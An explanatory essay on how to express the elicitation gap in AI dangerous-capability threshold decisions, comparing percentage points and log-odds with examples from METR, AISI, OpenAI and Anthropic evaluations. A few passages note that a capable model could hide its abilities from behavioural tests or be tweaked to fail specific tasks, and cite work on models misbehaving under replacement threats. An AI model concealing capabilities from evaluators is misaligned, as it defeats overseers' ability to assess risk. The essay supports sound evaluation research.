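# Choosing a scale for the elicitation gap in AI capability threshold decisions

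## Below-threshold verdicts and the gap that would overturn them

Elicitation is the work of getting an AI model to show what it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and the performance the same model could reach with better prompting, better tools, further training or a larger computing budget. AI companies decide whether each new model is capable enough of something dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, to need stronger safeguards. A company that decides it is not has reached a below-threshold verdict. If the tests drew out only part of the model's ability, that verdict may be wrong, depending on how much they missed. Evaluators can express the gap in several units, and the same gap can look negligible in one and alarming in another.

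### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards than a developer already has in place, which is roughly the definition in Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a model reaches a threshold when access to it would make someone significantly more able to cause severe harm than they would be with existing tools. The thresholds are stated in words. For instance, one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns significant help with chemical or biological weapons for people with a basic technical background.

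Evaluators can't test this directly, because none will let an amateur try to build a weapon, so they use proxy tasks. The Google DeepMind paper lists multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions that people grade, tasks the model works through on its own, and trials in which volunteers attempt something difficult with the model's help. The evaluator then picks a score above which it is no longer safe to rule out the dangerous ability. Some Anthropic staff have called that score the "yellow line" and the dangerous ability the "red line", as one of them explained in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an October 2024 forum post about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The yellow line should be lower, so that a model crosses it before becoming dangerous.

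If the model scores below the line, the developer has the basis for what the Google DeepMind paper calls an inability safety case. The developer can argue that because the model fails at the proxy tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous ability, so the extra safeguards are not yet necessary. The weak step is inferring that the model lacks the ability from its failure at the proxy tasks.

### Why a test score is only a lower bound

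An evaluator who sees a model fail a task learns only that it failed under those conditions, whereas a success shows that the model can do the task, barring memorised answers and lucky guesses. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that security measures must guard at least against the capabilities a model has demonstrated, and ought to go further, though nobody can be certain how much further. The paper adds that real settings may allow approaches the evaluators never thought to test.

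Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited them. They audited academic papers that evaluate language models in applied fields such as medicine and law. Among the full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether the testers had reasoning switched on. Dangerous-capability tests are a different literature and may well report their settings better, but a reader of any low score still has to ask what settings the testers used.

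*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that behavioural tests give no upper bound on a model's ability unless the model cooperates, because a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. In its framework, eliciting harder does not help against such a model, although a more discerning evaluator might. METR (2024), which tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, is more hopeful about a cruder case, in which someone has tweaked a model to fail the particular tasks in a test. Its elicitation guidelines say that active elicitation makes this harder to do. Estimates of the elicitation gap that come from trying better prompts and tools therefore rest on the assumption, seldom stated, that the model is not successfully hiding what it can do.

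### Where elicitation gaps come from

Most of the gap has more ordinary causes. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques for closing it. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to split up a task. They can give it a command line, a programming environment or internet access. They can generate many answers and keep the best one (best-of-N), or place the model in a scaffold, a program that feeds its output back to it and guides it through repeated steps. They can also have several copies of the model criticise one another's work. Finally, they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, or give it a larger inference budget, which means more computation while it works on its answer.

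Elicitation can have large effects. The Google DeepMind paper cites work by Glazunov and Brand that raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, using tools and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to write out its reasoning), among other techniques. The AI Security Institute says that elicitation can bring improvements comparable to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. These figures can't be compared directly, because the second is a multiple of training compute and doesn't show how much a benchmark score would rise. A score that cannot exceed 100% can rise twentyfold only if it starts at 5% or lower.

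METR's guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. Some are "spurious", such as when the model refuses on ethical grounds, a bug cuts off the task instructions, or the model submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. A small amount of training or a bug fix would remove these, so METR tells evaluators to repair them even during the final test, or to count the run as a success. Other failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. For these, METR asks evaluators to make a good-faith effort on a separate set of practice tasks and accept any failures that remain in the final test. A third group falls in between because it involves tradeoffs. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of budget, but a fix that helps on one kind of task may hurt on another.

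METR described this scheme as informed guesswork and had not yet used it in a full evaluation. METR also notes in its collection of evaluation resources that the scheme underestimates a model when an easily fixable limitation never shows up as a distinct failure, and overestimates it when an evaluator mistakes a real failure for a spurious one.

Small shortfalls can add up, so an evaluator who judges each omission minor has not shown that the total is minor. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine aspects of a test setup that each preserve 95% of what a model can do. If the losses multiply, 63% remains. At 90% each, 39% remains. They warn that treating the losses as independent is a simplification, since extra computation can make up for some missing scaffolding, for example.

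The gap can also change after the test. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that training and scaffolding methods might improve radically after a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The released model would then become more dangerous even if nobody built a new one. A developer can forecast such improvements and watch for them but probably cannot imitate in advance what the whole research community will try.

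Official and company guidance mostly sets the required level of elicitation according to what an attacker could do. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), elicitation should be at least state of the art, keep under-elicitation to a minimum and match what potential misusers could manage. One company whose framework is quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise scales its elicitation effort to the resources of the potential misusers it is concerned about. The reviewers approved of this link but wanted to know what resources the company had assumed and how much computation it had used for fine-tuning.

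Google DeepMind's paper starts from the same idea. There is always another way to improve a model's performance on a task, so elicitation has no natural stopping point. A developer could put in more effort than any attacker would, but the paper describes this as too conservative and a poor use of resources. It concludes that the appropriate amount of elicitation effort "remains an open question". Every below-threshold verdict is therefore provisional, and the developer has to argue about the size of the remaining gap.

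### The tipping point

Suppose a model's measured score, p, is below T, the score at which stronger safeguards would be needed. The tipping point is the smallest improvement that would raise p to T. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts and the threshold is 50%, the tipping point is 20 percentage points. The below-threshold verdict holds only if the elicitation gap is smaller than the tipping point. The evaluator can calculate the tipping point from p and T, subject to sampling error in p, but can't calculate the elicitation gap the same way because it depends on test runs that nobody carried out.

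Statisticians developed tipping-point analysis for clinical trials with some patient outcomes missing. *Enhanced Tipping-Point Displays*, by Liublinska and Rubin, credits Yan and colleagues with introducing it in 2009. The analyst varies the assumptions about the missing outcomes until the trial's conclusion changes, then judges whether assumptions that extreme are believable.

In a capability evaluation, the missing data are the scores the model would have earned with better elicitation. The method carries over well, but it does not provide a scale for judging the result. Course notes from the University of Washington say that a result gains credibility if the assumptions that would change it lie "sufficiently far" from the benchmark assumption, and leave the analyst to judge what is far. Trial statisticians must at least put a number on the departure from that assumption. *Estimating treatment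 effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes how they can add penalties to the values they filled in for missing patients and find the penalty at which the main conclusion would change. Other specialists can then argue about whether that penalty is plausible.

Even in a single unit, the answer depends on which score the evaluator treats as p. An early Anthropic test of autonomy, which commenters discuss under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, had five tasks, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. The model would reach the line by passing half of them, and one success in ten tries was apparently enough to pass a task. A model that had passed two tasks would need one more, which is 20 percentage points on the score for the whole test. But a model with only a 7% chance of success on each try has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries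 (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52; this calculation is illustrative and not Anthropic's). So raising the success rate per try on one task from 0% to 7% could overturn the verdict.

Sometimes there is no usable p. By early 2026, Claude models scored so close to the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the results were no longer very informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its verdict on automated AI research mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. The only tipping point available in such a case is the number of respondents who would have to change their minds.

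### "Large enough", in no stated unit

Developers have publicly made the argument from distance without stating the distance in any unit. Anthropic said in its evaluation report on the Claude 3 models, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, that the evaluators expected they had "substantially under-elicited" the model. Better fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding could raise its capabilities "quite substantially". The evaluation teams still did not believe it crossed any of the yellow lines.

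In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. In an entry from that month on its policy-updates page, Anthropic (2026) conceded that some recent evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting, but called the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. The post's writer did not believe the risk was low, though they agreed that better elicitation would probably not have made the models cross a threshold. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team then replied with a correction, conceding "significant under-elicitation" but seeing little danger that fuller testing would have changed the verdict, because "the distance to the thresholds was large enough".

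This is a tipping-point argument, and its logic is sound, because a gap can be significant and still be too small to bring a model to the threshold. But neither the gap nor the distance to the threshold has a number, so an outsider cannot check that the gap is smaller. The official announcement has the same problem. It said that standard techniques might have drawn out "slightly better" performance, and that the models were still "sufficiently far from the thresholds".

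"Slightly better" and "significant" could both describe the same gap. For example, if better prompting raised a success rate from 1% to 4%, most people would call the gain of three percentage points slight, but the success rate would also have quadrupled.

None of this did much harm in 2024, when even a critic accepted that the models were well short of the thresholds. A developer can be vague about units when the distance is very large in all of them. The distance has since become less clear. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

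Evaluation practice offers four scales for judging whether an elicitation gap is large enough to overturn a below-threshold verdict. Percentage points measure how many more attempts in every hundred would succeed. Log-odds measure the proportional change in the ratio of successes to failures, so doubling the odds of success is the same size of step from any starting point. Multiples of training compute measure how much more computation a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement without better elicitation. Multiples of task length measure how much longer the tasks within the model's reach become, based on the time a skilled person would need to do them.

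## The case for percentage points

The simplest way to state an elicitation gap is as a difference in pass rate, the share of task attempts that succeed. Pass rates are also the main statistics the AI Security Institute (AISI) reports from its tests of unreleased models, according to its *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

A gap in percentage points is the difference between two pass rates, which an evaluator gets by counting. To express the gap in multiples of training compute or task length, the evaluator also has to fit a curve to the results of many models or tasks, and if the curve is wrong, the gap is wrong too. If the developer has also set its threshold as a pass rate, the gap, the tipping point and the sampling error are all in percentage points.

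Percentage points also work when a model fails or passes every task. At 0% or 100% the log-odds are infinite, and a gain from 0% can't be expressed as a ratio. For example, before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They then ran it on five simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. Every model they tried scored 0% unless it received hints. If a better setup later succeeded in one attempt in twenty, the gain would be 5 points, but the ratio would be undefined.

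Percentage points also average correctly. The mean of the gains on individual tasks equals the gain in the mean score. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, prove the equivalent result for medical treatments and show that it fails for odds ratios. In their made-up trial, treatment raises the rate of an outcome from 20% to 60% in a small group and from 0.6% to 3.5% in a group ten times as large. The odds rise about sixfold in each group, but only about 3.9-fold in the two groups together. In percentage points, the gains are 40 and 2.9, and their average, weighted by group size, is 6.3, the same as the gain for everyone combined. (These figures come from the counts in their table.) If the groups were a few easy tasks and many hard ones, an evaluator could say how much of the overall gain came from each.

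Finally, percentage points convert directly into numbers of events. A gain of 8 points means one more success in every 12 or 13 attempts, which helps someone estimate how often an attacker would succeed. Doctors use the same calculation to work out how many patients they must treat to prevent one bad outcome. Colnet and colleagues cite two studies from 1992 in which doctors' willingness to treat depended on the scale used to report the benefit. They add that newspapers mostly report effects in relative terms, which sound more dramatic.

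### METR's 2024 study

In March 2024 METR used percentage points to measure how much a model could improve after its original training. It wanted to know how large a safety margin evaluators should add for improvements that the developer, or someone who had stolen the model, might make after testing. The models are long out of date, but few studies have measured an elicitation gap in such clear stages.

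METR put together 195 tasks in 12 families, writing some itself and taking others from public benchmarks. Questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and difficult science questions from GPQA each made up 20% of the weighted score. The rest included estimation problems, programming puzzles, server repairs, two very easy hacking exercises and one machine-learning experiment. If a family had fewer than ten tasks, METR ran each task three times, which also tripled the family's weight. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. METR intended this to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need, and scores had levelled off by that point.

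METR built six GPT-4 agents. The weakest used the base model, which predicts text but has not been post-trained to act as an assistant. METR gave it a simple scaffold with a command line and Python, and a short demonstration of how an agent behaves. The next two agents used OpenAI's March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4 in the same scaffold. For the other three, METR kept the June model and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's chat format, then added tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning. In the last agent, the model proposed eight actions at every step and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. METR also built four GPT-3.5 Turbo agents with the same sequence of scaffolds.

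OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's success rate from 5±2% to 30±6% (95% confidence intervals). METR gives this gain as 26 points, presumably because it subtracted unrounded figures. METR's work on the scaffold then raised the rate to 38±6%, but this further gain of 8 points was not statistically significant. Switching the most elaborate agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 helped about as much as OpenAI's post-training did.

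METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before they test it. More tentatively, it concluded that making a model dramatically more capable is not easy once this has been done competently. The 8-point gain was not statistically significant, but it may still be real. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the margin on the difference would be about ±8.5 points, so the true gain could be anything from roughly zero to 16 points. (This is a rough calculation and not METR's. The agents attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison would probably give a narrower range.) The result offers some reassurance to a developer with a tipping point of 20 points, but not to one with a tipping point of 10, because the true gain could be larger than that.

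METR warned that its choice of tasks might have inflated the differences. It picked tasks that it expected to be informative for these agents. For some task families, it first tried a GPT-4 Turbo agent on a few tasks and kept the family only if the agent had some success. METR had also spent only a day or two improving the base model's prompts, so the starting score of 5% may have been too low.

Other weaknesses could have made the measured gains too small. METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it left out several obvious techniques. It had also developed its scaffolds mainly for GPT-4, and the GPT-3.5 agents might have done better with the same attention. If so, the step between the two models was smaller than it looked.

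### Larger token budgets in 2026

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI, measured how much models improve when they can use far more tokens. The study ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with up to 100 tasks each. All the models used the same simple scaffold, could summarise their earlier work when they ran short of space, and could submit up to 999 answers per run. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether each answer was right and five without.

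| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
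| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

(HealthBench awards partial credit, so its gain is on the benchmark's own scale and is not a difference in pass rates.)

The two largest gains are bigger than the 8 points METR got from better scaffolds and less than half the 26 points from OpenAI's post-training, but this ranking doesn't mean much because the tasks are different. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points also rests on only 12 problems, so it amounts to about 1.4 more problems solved per run. Comparing the token budgets is more useful. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, whereas on a set of AISI's cybersecurity challenges, all ten of the newer models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million.

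In an earlier set of cybersecurity tests, described in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a rise that it says could cross a capability threshold. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so if a 10-point rise would change the verdict, a budget about 3.6 times as large would be enough. (This is an illustrative calculation, not AISI's.) The pattern can't continue all the way to 100%, but where it holds, an evaluator can use raw pass rates to predict how much extra computation would overturn a verdict.

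Developers have also used percentage points in release decisions. Wallace and colleagues tried several more ways of improving gpt-oss on hacking challenges, such as training it on another model's successful attempts and having it choose among several next steps. None added more than four points, and none would have brought it level with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its threshold. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

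People often write "percent" when they mean percentage points, which can make results ambiguous. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of this research for general readers, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by "~25%". The summary doesn't specify whether this means 25 points or a quarter of the earlier score. A model that started at 40% would reach 65% in the first case and 50% in the second.

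### Floor and ceiling effects

The main objection to percentage points is that the size of the gap depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose better prompting raises a model's success rate on moderately difficult tasks from 30% to 70%. The model always fails impossible tasks and always passes trivial ones, whatever the prompt. Three test suites would then give these results:

| Suite | Before | After | Gain |
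|---|---|---|---|
| 100 moderate tasks | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| 10 moderate tasks, 90 impossible | 3% | 7% | 4 points |
| 10 moderate tasks, 90 trivial | 93% | 97% | 4 points |

The model has improved by the same amount in each row, but the reported gain is ten times as large in the first. Impossible tasks create a floor effect, and trivial tasks a ceiling effect. The 0% scores on OpenAI's simulated networks may be a floor effect. Extra training could have brought gpt-oss much closer to completing an attack, and the gain in percentage points would still have been zero.

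A controlled experiment shows how much task difficulty can affect the gap between scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on two levels of the GAIA benchmark. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst scaffolds were 3 points apart on the easier level and 28 points apart on the harder one, after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. Opus solved about 83% of the easier questions with the simplest scaffold, so a better one could have added at most about 17 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, which may account for part of the 28-point gap. On coding tasks, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that switching scaffolds changed the pass rate by at most 8 points, even though token use varied by a factor of 40.

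METR (2024) accepted part of the objection in an example evaluation protocol, also from March 2024. It wrote that raw success rates would be an evenly spaced measure if the tasks were spread evenly over the levels of dangerous capability they require, and it agreed that going from 0% to 10% on a task ought to count for more than going from 70% to 80%.

But METR also gave a reason not to weight low scores too heavily. Most of its tasks were routine steps that a model would have to do reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. If the steps are independent, a model that manages each one 10% of the time has almost no chance of completing a dozen in a row. The chance is about 1.4% at 70% per step and about 7% at 80%. (This calculation is not METR's.) For this kind of threat, the ten points between 70% and 80% matter more than the ten between 0% and 10%. The first few points matter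 most when one success in many attempts is enough, as it may be for someone trying to build a weapon.

### Keeping the suite fixed

A defender of percentage points can reply that the mix of tasks doesn't matter as long as the suite stays the same. Suppose the developer thinks a model becomes dangerous when it can do half of the moderate tasks in the table. The threshold is then 50% on the first suite, 5% on the second and 95% on the third. The tipping points are 20, 2 and 2 points, and the elicitation gaps are 40, 4 and 4 points. In every case the gap is twice the tipping point, so the below-threshold verdict is wrong. The impossible and trivial tasks shrink both numbers by the same factor, but they make the result harder to detect, since random error can easily exceed a difference of 2 points. It would still be a mistake to compare a gap from one suite with a tipping point from another.

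This reply works best if the evaluator chooses tasks of widely varying difficulty and publishes them, or at least publishes how difficult they are, so that readers can see whether the model had room to improve. METR's protocol sorts tasks into difficulty levels and gives each level a fixed weight, so adding more easy tasks to a level doesn't change a model's expected score. Publishing the results for each task also helps, because a 10-point gain could mean that the model now always solves a tenth of the tasks, all of which it used to fail, or that it solves every task slightly more often. McFadyen and colleagues report these two kinds of improvement separately, and found both on most of their benchmarks when comparing newer models with older ones.

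A fixed suite still becomes less able to distinguish between models as they improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half could no longer reliably separate the best models. Older benchmarks were more likely to have this problem, while those put together by experts lasted longer. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, so this is weak evidence that publishing a suite is harmless. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a few hard tasks provide most of a benchmark's power to distinguish the best models, and that these tasks change as models improve.

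AISI has run into this ceiling with its own suite of short cybersecurity tasks. It normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate how long a task the models can handle. It therefore keeps the limit and a simple scaffold. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it understates what they can do and leaves part of the elicitation gap unmeasured. Harder tasks would give the models room to improve again, but the evaluator would have to measure the gap again, because percentage points from the old suite would not carry over to the new one.

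## The case for log-odds

A gain in percentage points depends on how difficult the tasks are. Log-odds can remove that dependence, so that the same improvement gets the same number on easy and hard tasks. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A model that passes 90% of its attempts succeeds nine times for every failure, so its odds are 9 and its log-odds are ln 9, or 2.20. The elicitation gap in log-odds is the log-odds after better elicitation minus the log-odds before it.

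| Pass rate | Odds | Log-odds | Pass rate after a gain of 1.0 in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.60 | 2.7% |
| 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 | 23.2% |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 73.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 96.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 99.6% |

A gain of 1.0 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72 from any starting point. It raises a model at 50% by 23 points, but a model at 1% by less than 2 points. Many studies instead report the odds ratio, which is the odds after a change divided by the odds before it. The gain in log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, so doubling the odds is a gain of 0.69.

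Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) defend log-odds in *Propensity Inference*, though for a different purpose. They measured how changes to an AI model's situation, such as a threat to replace it, affect how often it does things that humans would disapprove of. They consider a rise from 1% to 5% much more significant than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points. In log-odds the rises are 1.65 and 0.16. They also think it desirable that rises from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% should count as about equal, since each roughly doubles the odds. A ratio of pass rates would make the last rise look trivial, even though the model now fails half as often.

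That is a view about which changes should count as equal. Educational testing gives a reason to expect that a single improvement would actually produce changes that are equal in this sense.

### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory is a set of statistical models for working out how able students are and how difficult exam questions are from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, which Rasch published in 1960, each student has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)), which rearranges to:

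ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability rises by 1.0, the log-odds rise by 1.0 on every question, because the difficulties have not changed. The gain in percentage points still varies from question to question, as in the last column of the table.

For AI agents, the Stanford AIMS Lab counts each combination of model and scaffold as a separate test-taker, because the scaffold contributes substantially to performance. An evaluator can therefore enter the same model twice, with the original setup and with a better one, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the two abilities. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) makes a similar comparison between languages, assuming that a question is equally difficult in each. Subtracting a model's log-odds on the question in one language from its log-odds in another then cancels the difficulty. The same subtraction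 cancels difficulty when an evaluator compares two ways of prompting.

Measuring the gap in log-odds helps with floor and ceiling effects. A prompt that raises the success rate on moderate tasks from 30% to 70% adds 1.69 to the log-odds. On a very hard task, the same gain would raise the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. Adding very hard tasks to the suite would shrink the average gain in percentage points but, if the Rasch model is right, would leave the gain per task at 1.69 in log-odds. The Rasch model cannot represent a task that is impossible, for instance because the answer key is wrong.

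A more serious difficulty is that better elicitation may not help equally on every task. The two-parameter version of the theory allows for some variation by giving each question its own discrimination, *a*, so that a gain of 1.0 in ability adds *a* to the log-odds. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term for how well each model suits each question, since a model can be better at some questions than its overall ability would predict. Elicitation probably has uneven effects of this kind. A web browser helps a model look up a fact but does little for a logic puzzle. Training a model to follow instructions is more likely to help on all tasks.

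### METR's gains in log-odds

In METR's 2024 study, OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to 30%, and METR's own work on the scaffold raised it to 38%. In log-odds, the first gain is 2.10 and the second 0.36 (our conversions, not METR's). The gain from post-training is about six times the gain from scaffolding in log-odds, compared with about three times in percentage points.

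The second gain is still not statistically significant. With independent errors, it would be about 0.36 ± 0.38.

The first gain is less certain than it looks, because log-odds are very sensitive to small differences near zero. METR gave the starting score as 5 ± 2%. The gain was 2.63 if the true score was 3%, and 1.74 if it was 7%. That range is 42% of the central estimate of 2.10. In percentage points, the gain would be 27 or 23, a range of only 16% of the central estimate. Rounding alone could move the log-odds gain between 2.21 and 2.00, because a published score of 5% could be anything from 4.5% to 5.5%.

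If better prompts had brought the base model to 10%, the first gain would have been 20 points instead of 25. In log-odds it would have been 1.35 instead of 2.10, and the ratio between the two steps would have dropped from about six to less than four. This sensitivity is a drawback for dangerous-capability tests, where a model well short of a threshold may pass very few tasks.

### Why suite averages understate the gap

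METR's figures are averages over many tasks, so a gain in log-odds calculated from them can differ from the average gain on the individual tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on half the tasks in a suite and 90% of the time on the rest, so its average is 50%. If better elicitation adds 1.0 to the log-odds on every task, the hard tasks rise to 23.2% and the easy ones to 96.1%, which brings the average to 59.6%. An evaluator who sees only the two averages would calculate a gain of 0.39 in log-odds rather than 1.0.

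No task started at 50%, but the averages don't show this. Each percentage point adds only about 0.04 to the log-odds at 50%, compared with about 0.11 at 10% or 90%. Converting the averages to log-odds therefore applies the lowest rate on the scale to the whole gain.

Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility and have studied it mainly in medical research. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, give an extreme example. A treatment multiplies every patient's odds of some outcome by ten, but some patients were almost certain to have that outcome anyway and others almost certain not to. Comparing the whole treated group with the whole untreated group gives an odds ratio of about 1.6. The difference would remain in a perfectly run trial with any number of patients, because the ratio of ten describes the effect on a patient with a known starting risk, while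 1.6 describes the effect across the whole population.

The gain calculated from averages shrinks as the starting points become more varied. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) works through an example in which two equal groups each have a log-odds gain of 1.0. If the groups start at about 18% and 62%, the averages give a gain of 0.79. If they start at about 3% and 92%, the averages give 0.19. *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* found in simulations that the discrepancy also grows with the size of the effect. Averages therefore understate elicitation gains most when the gains are large and the suite covers a wide range of difficulty.

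The average alone doesn't reveal how much correction a gap needs, because the population-level figure generally depends on the full distribution of starting risks, not just their mean (*Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis*, 2022). The direction is predictable, though, since non-collapsibility moves an estimate towards no effect but never past it (*Rothman diagrams*, 2023). An elicitation gap might therefore look too small, but an improvement on every task will not look like a decline. Underestimating the gap is still the dangerous error when a developer wants to show that the gap is small.

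The problem almost disappears when the model rarely succeeds on any task. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, argues that the problem is trivial for rare diseases and that most published examples are fairly extreme. In his own example, 22.5% of people have the disease, and the odds ratio is 2.43 before adjusting for sex and 2.50 after. On a suite where half the tasks start at a 1% success rate and half at 3%, a log-odds gain of 1.0 on every task becomes 0.99 when calculated from the average success rates.

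But a low average is not enough, because the odds can be high in a subgroup even if they are low overall, as Pearce also notes. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on five tasks and 0.5% of the time on another 95. Its average is about 5%, which looks like consistent failure. A log-odds gain of 1.0 on every task would raise the average to only 6.1%, a gain of 0.21. METR's gains of 2.10 and 0.36 probably understate the gain on a typical task, but the averages don't show by how much.

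A developer who calculates the gap and the tipping point from the same suite averages will still reach the right verdict, because log-odds rise whenever the score rises. But it would be a mistake to treat this gap as the gain on an individual task. In the example with half the tasks at 10% and half at 90%, someone who applied the gap of 0.39 to each task would expect a task at 50% to rise to 59.6%, when it would rise to 73.1%.

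### Zero scores and lucky guesses

Since log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, an evaluator has to adjust such scores before calculating a gain. A common adjustment in statistics is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts. Another is to replace extreme scores with less extreme ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines benchmark results into an index of AI capabilities, changes a score of 0% to 0.1% and 100% to 99.9% (*Methodology*).

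Either adjustment makes the gap finite, but the choice between them can largely determine its size. Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts at a cyberattack, then succeeds once in 20 with a better setup, a gain of 5 percentage points. Adding 0.5 to the counts of successes and failures for each setup gives a gain of 1.15 in log-odds, while changing 0% to 0.1% gives 3.96. If the model had instead gone from 0 to 10 successes in 200 attempts with each setup, the gain would still be 5 percentage points, but adding 0.5 to the counts would give 3.10 in log-odds.

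Epoch AI limits the influence of extreme scores by including a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%. A developer whose model fails every task in a single suite can't do this. It would be more honest for the developer to report the counts and say that the log-odds gain is unknown.

Multiple-choice questions cause a different problem, since random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, note that the Rasch model can be extended with a guessing parameter. The success rate is then c + (1 − c) times the rate the Rasch formula would give, where c is the chance of guessing correctly. To remove the effect of guessing, an evaluator calculates (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed success rate, and takes the log-odds of the result.

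Correcting for guessing can change the gain a lot. On four-option questions, a rise from 30% to 40% is a gain of 0.44 in log-odds before the correction. The correction lowers the pass rates to 6.7% and 20%, which raises the gain to 1.25. A model that scores exactly 25% has a corrected pass rate of 0%, so its log-odds are again infinite. A model that scores slightly below 25% by bad luck has a negative corrected pass rate, for which log-odds are undefined.

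Guessing could account for the starting score in METR's study. GPQA questions, which normally have four options, made up 20% of the weighted score. If METR kept that format, an agent that guessed on every GPQA question and failed everything else would score 5%, the same as the base model. The base model may have succeeded in other ways, and it may have failed to submit many answers. But if it was guessing, its real ability was lower than 5% implies, and the gain from post-training was larger than 2.10.

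### Fitting task by task

Most of these problems come from converting a single average into log-odds. A defender of the unit can reply that evaluators should instead fit an item response model to the results of individual attempts. They would estimate a difficulty for each task and a single gain from better elicitation, which the model adds to the log-odds of success on every task. Because this estimates the gain on each task directly, evaluators would not need to correct for the spread of difficulty. The model can also include a guessing parameter.

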